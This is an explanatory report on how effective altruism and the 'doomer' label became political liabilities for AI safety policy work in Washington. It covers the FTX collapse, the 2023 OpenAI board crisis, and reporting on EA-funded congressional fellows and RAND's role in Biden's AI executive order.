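# Effective altruism ties and the "doomer" label as political liabilities in Washington

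## What is effective altruism, and why does it fund AI policy work?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun in Oxford around 2009, whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money or time. Its first causes were malaria and extreme poverty. Part of the movement later turned to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and people with links to it supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety policy in Washington, which aims to have the US government reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Opponents of AI regulation have used those links to attack such work. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, quotes a September 2026 Defense Department post on X: "Americanism, not effective altruism."

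### From malaria nets to the far future

The case for effective altruism starts with differences in the cost of saving a life. Governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save one life, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, while a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets can save a child for about $5,500. The second figure comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Effective altruists hold that a stranger's child counts for as much as a neighbor's, and on that view the same budget does roughly 180 times more good in a malarial region. They look for other gaps of this kind by asking how large a problem is, how far extra money would go toward solving it, and how many people already work on it.

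According to Giving What We Can, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher influenced by the ethicist Peter Singer, decided in 2009 to give a large part of his income to effective charities. That November, he and fellow philosopher William MacAskill launched the organization for others willing to do the same. Members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Sixty-four people joined in the first year, with pledges worth $21 million.

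These philosophers argued that if a child's distance from the donor makes no moral difference, neither does the century in which the child lives. MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017 for the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, according to The Conversation's *Longtermism*. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go further, arguing that the most important feature of what people do today is its impact on the far future.

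Effective altruists reason in terms of expected value, which is the size of a payoff multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of £300 is worth £3. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) applies this to the human future. Suppose there is only a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, and that ten billion people live in each century until then. The expected number of future people is still 100 trillion. If £1 billion of grants could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that would prevent this future by 0.001%, or one in 100,000, the grants would save one hundred-thousandth of those 100 trillion lives in expectation. That is a billion lives, or one per pound. A £10,000 donation would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with about four if it went to the best health charities.

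Almost all of that result comes from counting people who do not exist yet. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and only the eight billion people alive now count, the same £10,000 saves 0.8 lives, which makes the bed nets the better buy. But a donor who thinks the grants could cut the risk by 0.01% would expect the same money to save eight lives, and would prefer the AI grant even without giving any weight to future generations. Donors may therefore fund AI safety because they are longtermists, or because they have a high estimate of the danger and of how much money can reduce it.

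The argument relies on assumed numbers, and people both inside and outside philosophy have objected to it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their case may depend on a controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist in Hindustan Times, argues that nobody can do sums that stretch so far ahead, and that in crude arithmetic even a slight chance of extinction outweighs the needs of people now living. According to Harris, in *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad finds that the case for reducing extinction risk is weaker when the risk is higher. For example, if humanity faces a 20% chance of destruction in every century, it will last about five centuries on average, so averting disaster in this one secures a short future rather than a billion years. On this view, extinction would still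 be terrible and preventing it would still matter a good deal, but it would no longer matter vastly more than everything else.

### Why AI, and why Washington

AI ranks high on the criteria effective altruists use to choose causes. *Effective altruism in depth* describes a worst case in which people lose control of systems far more capable than themselves, and contrasts the few thousand researchers working to prevent it with the hundreds of thousands or more who work to make AI more powerful. Greaves and colleagues add that advanced AI systems may come to make important decisions for governments and other institutions, and could outlast any particular machine because anyone can copy their code. Whatever values such systems start with might then persist for a very long time, so early work on those values could have unusually lasting effects.

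Much of the early effort went into ideas and technical research. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the problem to a wide audience. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and people inspired by EA helped start safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker with roots in the movement, reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Some effective altruists helped found AI companies because they thought people who understood the dangers should control the technology. The Economist argued in a leader that this probably sped up AI, since more laboratories meant more competition.

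That competition is a large part of the argument for policy work. Safety research protects the public only if developers use it, and a company that slows down to use it may lose ground to one that does not, whereas a law binds them all. These donors were also used to funding experts to advise governments. In 2016 Open Philanthropy became the largest funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies how governments should respond to pandemics. In 2021 Greaves and colleagues named OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, as places where people were already working to steer AI toward good outcomes.

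### The donors and what they fund

The main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna quit her job as a journalist in 2010 to work on giving most of the money away. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025), she found few people in the field who chose causes rigorously. In 2011 the couple set up a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. Its partnership with GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which researches and recommends grants. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* puts the couple's giving through Good Ventures at more than $5 billion, across causes that range from global health to housing. Coefficient Giving makes grants in about a dozen areas, including AI safety, where the *AI safety funder bulletin*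 ranks it as by far the biggest funder.

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian billionaire who helped create Skype, is another important donor to work on AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a third until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of executives at Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude. It predicts that Coefficient Giving will channel a good part of the new philanthropy that would follow if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

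In AI policy these donors pay for several types of organization:

- Fellowship programs place technical specialists in government and cover their salaries. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, is the one that figures most in the Washington controversy.
- Think tanks write policy proposals and brief officials.
- Research institutes study the technology itself, its failures and ways to control it.
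- Advocacy groups press for particular bills and try to win over the public.

Many of these are AI safety groups, nonprofits that work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Some, but not all, have EA ties.

Under American law, the political work an organization may do depends on its legal form. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may conduct research, educate the public and do limited lobbying, but it may not support or oppose candidates. A nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit for its cause and take some part in elections, as long as electoral work is not its main activity. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A single network can include more than one of these. InfluenceWatch, a website that the conservative Capital Research Center runs to track political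 nonprofits, lists an Open Philanthropy Action Fund as the political arm of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

### Ties to the movement, and the word "doomer"

An "EA tie" can mean believing in the movement's ideas, taking money from its donors, working now or in the past for one of its organizations, or having a personal link to it through a spouse, relative or close friend. News stories and political attacks often use one phrase for all four, although a grant is weak evidence of what its recipient thinks, and a marriage is even weaker evidence of what a spouse thinks.

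Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has ties to EA through his company's money and the people he works with, but he has not claimed the belief. Scribner cites reporting by Time that found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders, and adds that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. People can hold a belief and decline the name for it, so what someone calls himself does not settle the matter. Holding the belief without such ties is more common and attracts no attention. For example, a nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities because MacAskill's books persuaded her has the belief, but she may never have met a grantmaker or worked for an EA organization.

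"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. It describes an opinion about AI, whereas "effective altruist" describes an affiliation, and neither implies the other. An effective altruist may have no view on AI. Olvera (2026) notes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that MacAskill, who co-founded the movement, found the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its arguments disappointing. Olvera has been in EA circles since 2017 and knows AI safety from the inside. She describes the people who put the odds of extinction above 50% as a loud minority in that field, and writes that many newcomers join it because they worry about AI, without first being involved in EA. She is defending the movement and gives no count, so "minority" is her informed impression.

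There is firmer evidence that alarm about AI extends well beyond the movement. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A "moderate risk" is a lower bar than most uses of "doomer" imply. Still, the movement claims only tens of thousands of adherents worldwide, so nearly everyone who shares the worry must be outside it. The two groups overlap most among longtermists and the organizations their donors support, which helps explain why people in Washington so readily treat "effective altruist" and "doomer" as synonyms.

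### Who belongs to the movement

Opponents also draw on the movement's demographics. In its own 2024 survey, which 2,078 people completed, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or center-left, 11.9% in the center, and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarian. Respondents were 68.8% male and 75% white, and their average age was 32.4. Of those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one in the world's top 25. Nolan and Forlini call the movement "in some ways a textbook political target" for President Trump, and note that people with this profile are easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite.

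The tilt to the left has weakened slightly. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 76.6% of respondents leaned left and 2.9% leaned right. The difference may partly reflect who chose to answer, since the earlier survey had 3,567 respondents. Some people also seem to have changed their views. Of the 228 people on the left in 2022 whom the researchers could track to 2024, about 27% had moved to the center-left.

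Nobody knows the true makeup of the movement, and the researchers suspect that its less committed members are also less likely to take the survey. The respondents are volunteers from many countries, and most have nothing to do with American politics. Even among the most engaged, only 12.8% gave government and policy as their main career strategy. The survey is decent evidence that a committed effective altruist is probably to the left of a Republican official. It is much weaker evidence about the staff of any given AI safety group in Washington, some of whom have never belonged to the movement.

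## What did the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis do to the movement's name?

Until November 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known effective altruist and very good publicity for the movement. MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT, and persuaded him to try "earning to give", taking a lucrative job in order to donate the income. Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and he was worth billions before he turned thirty. Early in 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser, to pay for work on AI risk, pandemics and other longtermist causes. By September it had committed about $160 million.

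FTX failed in a little over a week that November. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but the exchange could not pay them because Alameda had spent or lost about $8 billion of their money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The Future Fund's staff resigned before FTX filed for bankruptcy and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of the grants it had promised. Groups that had already received grants risked losing them, because a bankruptcy estate can sue to recover money an insolvent company gave away. Effective Ventures, then the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million, all that it had received from FTX in 2022.

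### The money in Washington

Bankman-Fried was also one of the largest political donors in the country. He made about $40 million in disclosed federal contributions for the 2022 elections, nearly all of it to Democrats and much of it through Protect Our Future, a super PAC that campaigned on pandemic prevention. He funded Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group that his brother Gabe ran from a townhouse near the Capitol. The group pressed Congress to spend billions of dollars preparing for the next outbreak.

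Prosecutors later said that more than $100 million of FTX customers' money had gone into political contributions, some of it through colleagues who gave in their own names to hide the source. One of them, Ryan Salame, gave over $20 million, mostly to Republicans, and pleaded guilty to making unlawful contributions. Politicians in both parties had taken customers' money, and many hurried to get rid of it. Becca Balint, who had just won Vermont's seat in the House, announced that she would give a $2,900 contribution from Bankman-Fried to charity. FTX's new managers warned recipients that even if they gave the money to charity, the estate could still demand the same sum for its creditors.

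When Sam Bankman-Fried was funding candidates, Congress was deciding which agency should oversee cryptocurrency trading, and FTX had a lot of money at stake. Several of the candidates his super PAC supported were friendly to the industry. The super PAC denied that it served his business, but once he had turned out to be a fraud, few people in Washington had any reason to trust the denial.

Hardly any of this lobbying concerned AI, but it still mattered to AI policy. A congressional office that had listened to a rich effective altruist about one kind of catastrophe, and then had to explain his donation to a local newspaper, had good reason to be careful when others from the movement offered free expertise on another.

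### Does the fraud reflect on the movement's ideas?

Defenders of the movement answer that one donor's fraud has no bearing on AI risk, and logically they are right. Whether people can control systems more capable than themselves depends on facts about those systems, which Bankman-Fried's conduct did not change.

Critics reply with two objections to the movement's judgment, the first of which concerns its reasoning. The New Republic argues that longtermist effective altruism sits close to a "moral permission structure" that excuses great wealth as a step toward a better future, though it grants that this is not true of everyone in the movement. Bankman-Fried did take expected-value reasoning to an extreme. In a 2022 podcast, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would keep taking a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and he was willing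 to. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, since 0.51 times 2 is 1.02, so after ten rounds it is about 22% higher than at the start. But the chance that anything is left by then is 0.51 to the tenth power, or roughly one in 840. Someone who found that bet attractive might also gamble with other people's deposits.

Still, this is an inference about Bankman-Fried's motives, and the critics' own evidence weakens it. The New Republic also cites messages he exchanged with a journalist after the collapse, in which he more or less admitted that his talk of ethics had been a cover. If it was, the philosophy did not drive the fraud, although it did help people believe him. MacAskill condemned him within days and cited passages by himself and other leading effective altruists that warned against doing harm for the sake of a greater good.

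The movement's record is worse on the other part of the reply, deference to donors. According to Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, early Alameda employees with EA ties tried to force Bankman-Fried out in April 2018 over his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They failed, resigned together, and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism not to trust him. He was a trustee of the Centre's American branch at the time and remained one until 2019. Effective altruists were thus among the first to recognize his dishonesty and recklessness, but the movement still went on to make him its public face. Obsolete, which is broadly sympathetic to the movement, attributes this to a habit of celebrating heroic individuals and neglecting the institutions that would keep them in check.

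### Five days at OpenAI

The movement was in the news again a year after FTX failed and a month after the first press reports on EA-funded fellows in Congress. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications." The board also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he quit. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her on Sunday night with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, offered Altman his own laboratory. Fortune (2023) reported that by Monday hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking the board to resign. On Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman.

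OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity and not to investors, which is why four people could do this without asking anyone who had money at stake. The four had very different links to effective altruism:

- Helen Toner had a tie by employment. She had worked with Holden Karnofsky at GiveWell, and according to *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup* it was he who invited her to join the board in 2021. By 2023 she was a director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington.
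- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain.
- Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Obsolete asked several long-standing effective altruists about him, and none thought he was one.
- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, feared what advanced AI might do but had no known tie to the movement.

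A week before Sam Altman's firing, an OpenAI spokesman said that none of the directors were effective altruists. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* contrasted that statement with the directors' links to the movement. The statement was misleading about at least two of them, but press accounts that placed all four in the movement were also wrong.

Investors blamed effective altruism for the OpenAI crisis before the week was out. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back a technology that promised free doctors for everyone. He also mocked Toner's title at her Washington think tank. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who was advising Altman and later took charge of OpenAI's global affairs, has insisted that rogue effective altruists staged a coup. The chief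 executive of Cohere, a rival AI company, complained to his staff of the movement's "self righteousness" in a letter that BNN Bloomberg (2023) described. In Washington, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* drew a policy lesson from the crisis, tracing the board's worries about AI safety to the movement's "outsized influence" in Silicon Valley.

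FTX made all this easier to believe. Roberts (2023), in a cryptocurrency newsletter, treated the two affairs as a series and thought it a safe bet that the second would make the movement "even less popular than it is already." Even Jaan Tallinn, one of the movement's main donors, told Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) that the crisis showed how fragile voluntary governance on EA lines was, and that the world should not rely on it. For supporters of AI legislation, that was an argument for passing it. Their opponents saw in the crisis a small sect that had nearly destroyed a company worth more than $80 billion.

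### Why the directors fired Altman

The EA explanation has not held up well. OpenAI rejected part of it at the time, telling staff that the firing resulted from a breakdown in communication and was not related to safety practices. The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they had the authority to dismiss him but had acted in haste and without a full inquiry, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

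A committee of the board that had confirmed Altman in his job commissioned the review, so it deserves some caution. Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*, which summarizes a 2026 investigation in The New Yorker, reports that the lawyers gave their findings orally and that no written report exists. But people with opposite interests agree with the review's main point. Sutskever had compiled some 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents into memos for his fellow directors, and the first item on a list of Altman's habits was "Lying." In 2026, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been considering his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner told the same court that Sutskever had started the discussions, and that the reason was a "pattern of behavior"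 involving honesty and candor (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes testimony from Murati, who has no known link to the movement, describing Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another."

Altman said under oath, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to California Insider. The New Yorker's reporters, who spoke to more than a hundred people, said on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found an accumulation of smaller acts rather than a single decisive one.

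Some of the alleged deceptions were about safety, though. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, drawing on a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved one. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2024), she said Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. A chief executive's dishonesty also matters more to a director who thinks AI could end in catastrophe. Sutskever said he did not think Altman should have his "finger on the button."

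The vote count limits how much of Altman's firing the movement can explain. The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, so removing Altman took all four of the others. Toner and McCauley needed the votes of two colleagues who had no real EA tie, one of whom had started the effort, and those two also needed theirs. The evidence supports saying that people with EA ties took part in the firing and that fear of advanced AI made some directors less forgiving, but not that effective altruism was the reason for it.

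The other version was useful to Altman's side, and it was circulating before the board voted. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), relays Hagey's account that the investor Peter Thiel had already warned Altman that "EAs" had convinced half the company and would try to destroy it. Mowshowitz, who shares the worry about AI, calls Thiel's story false and argues that such talk made Altman more inclined to deceive his board.

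### What the public noticed, and what insiders noticed

Most Americans did not know what effective altruism was, either before FTX failed or after the OpenAI board crisis. In April 2022, seven months before FTX failed, Rethink Priorities, a research organization with roots in the movement, surveyed 6,130 American adults. About 19% said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6% had both heard of it and passed the researchers' checks that they knew what it was. In October 2023, 16% said they had heard of it, and between 1% and 3% passed the checks. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults in early 2025, the figures were 12% and 1–2%. Such claims are unreliable without a check, since 8% of the same respondents said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up.

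The few people who know the movement mostly like it. In the 2025 survey, 65–70% of them viewed it favorably and 20–28% unfavorably. *Pulse 2024* reports a narrower split, 51% to 38%, among those who passed the strictest check. Rethink does not regard the change as reliable, and 1% or 2% of a few thousand people is too small a sample to establish one.

Few people mentioned FTX when asked about the movement. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) gathers several surveys from the months after the collapse. In one, 13 of the 233 students who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. That count probably understates the harm, because the interviewers asked what the term meant and where the students had first heard it, but did not ask whether anything had changed their opinion.

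The FTX collapse lowered many effective altruists' opinion of their own movement. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) reports a survey of effective altruists from December 2022. Of the 951 people who rated their satisfaction with the movement for both before and after the crisis, 43% were less satisfied afterward and 4% were more satisfied. Over 30% of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Satisfaction had not recovered a year later. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) gives an average of 6.99 out of 10 just after the collapse and 6.77 a year later. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP, in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), that the movement was growing again after several difficult years, and he pointed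 to attendance at its New York conference.

Washington is a different audience from either of these. Congressional staff, political reporters and technology investors are outside the movement, but they are much more likely than the average voter to have heard of both effective altruism and FTX. In the 2025 survey, people who knew of both gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 from those who knew of the movement but not FTX. The sample is tiny, and people who follow the news closely may have had other reasons for disliking the movement. The surveys from just after the collapse show an even larger gap, but with a very wide margin of error.

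None of these surveys sampled officials or their staff. The nearest thing to evidence is a remark in the 2023 compilation, whose authors had heard that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX and found this plausible. One of them suspected, though, that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimate how much anyone outside the movement cares about its scandals.

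## What did reporters find about EA-funded staff in Washington?

In October 2023 Politico began a series by Brendan Bordelon, who covers tech lobbying, on AI advisers whose pay came from donors with EA ties. Bordelon showed that these donors had paid for staff in some of the offices that mattered most to AI policy, and that a think tank they supported had helped with a presidential order. Neither he nor the reporters who followed him showed that any of these staff had changed a policy to suit a funder.

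### The fellows in Congress

The first article ran on October 13 under the headline "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington." Its main finding, as recounted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), was that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to develop AI legislation, and each of them had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan to license AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee.

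The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which was then about a year old. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023), its founders meant it for lawmakers who could not keep up with AI, and its placements last one or two years. Horizon's fellowship grew out of one that Open Philanthropy had run. In its call for applicants to that earlier fellowship, Open Philanthropy offered fully funded placements of 6 or 12 months in executive offices, congressional offices and think tanks, and did not ask for policy experience.

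Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. Open Philanthropy's website lists the grant as $2,869,940, divided among individual fellows, their host organizations, and the cost of running the program. The same page names the fellows and their hosts, so Lazzaro's claim that the grantmaker exerted its influence "covertly" is hard to defend. It would be more accurate to say that few people who dealt with a Senate aide would have thought to look up who paid him.

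The reporting established the placements and the funding, but not the takeover claimed in the headline. It also did not establish that the fellows would draw Congress toward long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now, a fear Bordelon attributed to critics. Proving that would take a bill or a position that changed because of a fellow, and some sign that the fellow was serving the funder rather than the senator. The placements can't settle the matter because the offices writing AI bills also had the most use for an AI specialist, so a funder seeking influence and a senator seeking help would have produced much the same list.

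### How an outside body can pay a government worker

Lazzaro gives the legal basis as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the government borrow people whose skills it has trouble hiring. For a federal agency, the arrangement works like this:

1. The agency finds someone with the skills it needs at a university, a qualifying nonprofit or another eligible organization.
2. The agency and that organization sign a written agreement on the assignment and its terms, including who will pay.
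3. The person works under the agency's direction but can stay on the home organization's payroll. The government may repay all of the cost, part of it or none.
4. When the assignment ends, the person goes back to the home organization or looks for a permanent job in government.

Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the federal Office of Personnel Management. Senator Ted Cruz complained about this in a July 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). To find out how many borrowed specialists work on AI, outsiders therefore have to ask each agency or rely on what the sponsors choose to publish.

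Lazzaro and other journalists cite the same Act for fellows on Capitol Hill, but Congress also has its own rules. The Senate requires anyone who works full time in one of its offices for more than 90 days on outside pay to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. House ethics guidance forbids offices from giving fellows duties that would benefit the sponsoring organization, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. That rule is much easier to apply to an engineer whose employer has a tax break pending than to a fellow whose sponsor's donors want Congress to take AI risk more seriously, since almost any competent work on AI safety might advance that aim.

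### Is it a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton, who directs the congressional oversight program at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him as saying that the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress" and may have them write the laws that govern it.

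The word "industry" is imprecise, because the money came from a foundation, although its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. But the objection doesn't depend on that word or on anyone having misbehaved. People have a conflict of interest as soon as they have a reason to favor a party other than the one they work for. A fellow may hope for a renewal or a later job at an organization with the same donors. The senator also has little reason to ask awkward questions about an expert who costs the office nothing.

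Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and leaves the choice of a fellow's work entirely to the host organization. Someone close to the institute added that fellows disagree about both effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Even if this is right and nobody gives the fellows orders, a funder has influence when it can choose which subjects get specialists, and Open Philanthropy chose to fund AI and biosecurity.

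Horizon also says its many donors span the political spectrum, but this is difficult to check. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million, about 39% of the total. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on other donors' money, so these totals don't show who originally gave it.

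Another defense is that such arrangements are common, and some of the best evidence comes from Politico. In March 2022 it reported that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was helping to pay for staff in the White House science office. In December 2023, less than two months after the Horizon article, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting six AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Heinrich and Rounds had fellows from that program too. This undercuts the idea of a takeover by effective altruists, since the same senators were accepting help from several sources. It doesn't answer Stretton's objection, which applies at least as well to a fellow whose program Google supports.

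Horizon's defenders have a stronger argument when they ask where else Congress would get its expertise. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, company briefings fill the gap when offices lack technical knowledge, and Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in a single year. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, describes a trip to Austin that a technology industry nonprofit arranged for a dozen congressional aides. The aides met executives and lobbyists from companies that want Congress to override state AI laws. A fellow with no employer in the industry is probably a less partial adviser than those hosts, but he is also in the office every day and sees drafts that a lobbyist never would.

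### RAND and Biden's executive order

In mid-December the series covered RAND, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, has long had ties to effective altruism and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key part in the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30 of that year.

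The evidence here was better than in the fellowship story because some of it came from Matheny himself. Days before the signing, he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a "key executive action" that the White House would take the following week. Cruz set out the rest of the reporting in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). A RAND spokesperson had said that the organization offered initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported a larger role: RAND staff supplied substantial written drafts and were especially involved in the order's fourth section. That section required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their work and the results of their safety tests.

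Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. If so, RAND got what it asked for, though it made the requests in a public hearing. Cruz was arguing against the order, and some of his letter is wrong. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies," meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but according to VentureBeat, Matheny had left it at the end of 2023.

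This is the closest the series comes to showing that donors' money influenced a policy. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker worried about advanced AI, paid the think tank RAND to study it, and RAND then helped the White House write rules on it. Bordelon did not show that Open Philanthropy asked for the provisions or saw the drafts. RAND exists to advise the government, and the White House was free to ignore its advice. The people involved worked for RAND and were not Horizon fellows, and the officials who received their drafts knew they worked for RAND.

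### The letter to NIST

The order gave new work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets technical standards. NIST was starting an AI Safety Institute. On December 14, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the institute's plans to fund outside research. Politico presented the letter as a warning about a grant NIST planned to give RAND, and tied RAND to the technology billionaires behind Open Philanthropy.

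The letter was about the quality of the science. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that the members called findings in the field "often self-referential" and said they lack the benefit of criticism from outside experts. The members noted that researchers disagree even about basic definitions. They worried that NIST might pay for evaluation methods that do not measure what they claim to, or for research that companies keep secret, and they asked for a briefing on how it would award the money. Nextgov's account of the letter mentions neither RAND nor effective altruism. Politico may still be right about which grant the members had in mind, and VentureBeat also reported concern in Congress about a partnership between NIST and RAND. But the members' stated complaint applied to all AI safety research, whoever paid for it.

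The letter is also some evidence against the view that the fellows controlled their hosts. Politico had found an Open Philanthropy fellow at the House Science Committee. Two months later, the committee's chairman and senior Democrat jointly questioned the field that Open Philanthropy had done much to build.

### "An epic infiltration"

Bordelon made the broadest claim in his last article of the year, writing that "a small army of adherents" to effective altruism was dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. He quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called it "an epic infiltration," a phrase other outlets picked up. The researcher may have been well placed to know, but one unnamed person's impression cannot establish that a single group dominated how all three approached AI.

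VentureBeat asked people outside the movement about the claim in January 2024 and got mixed answers. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, called both effective altruism and its opposite, a movement for faster AI development, unhelpful to policy. He also said RAND's structure would not let anyone push an ideology there. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said officials had been working on AI risks long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles." Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, thought it wrong to assume that calls for tighter security around AI models were just cynical business. But he complained that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk looks trivial.

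### From who pays to what people believe

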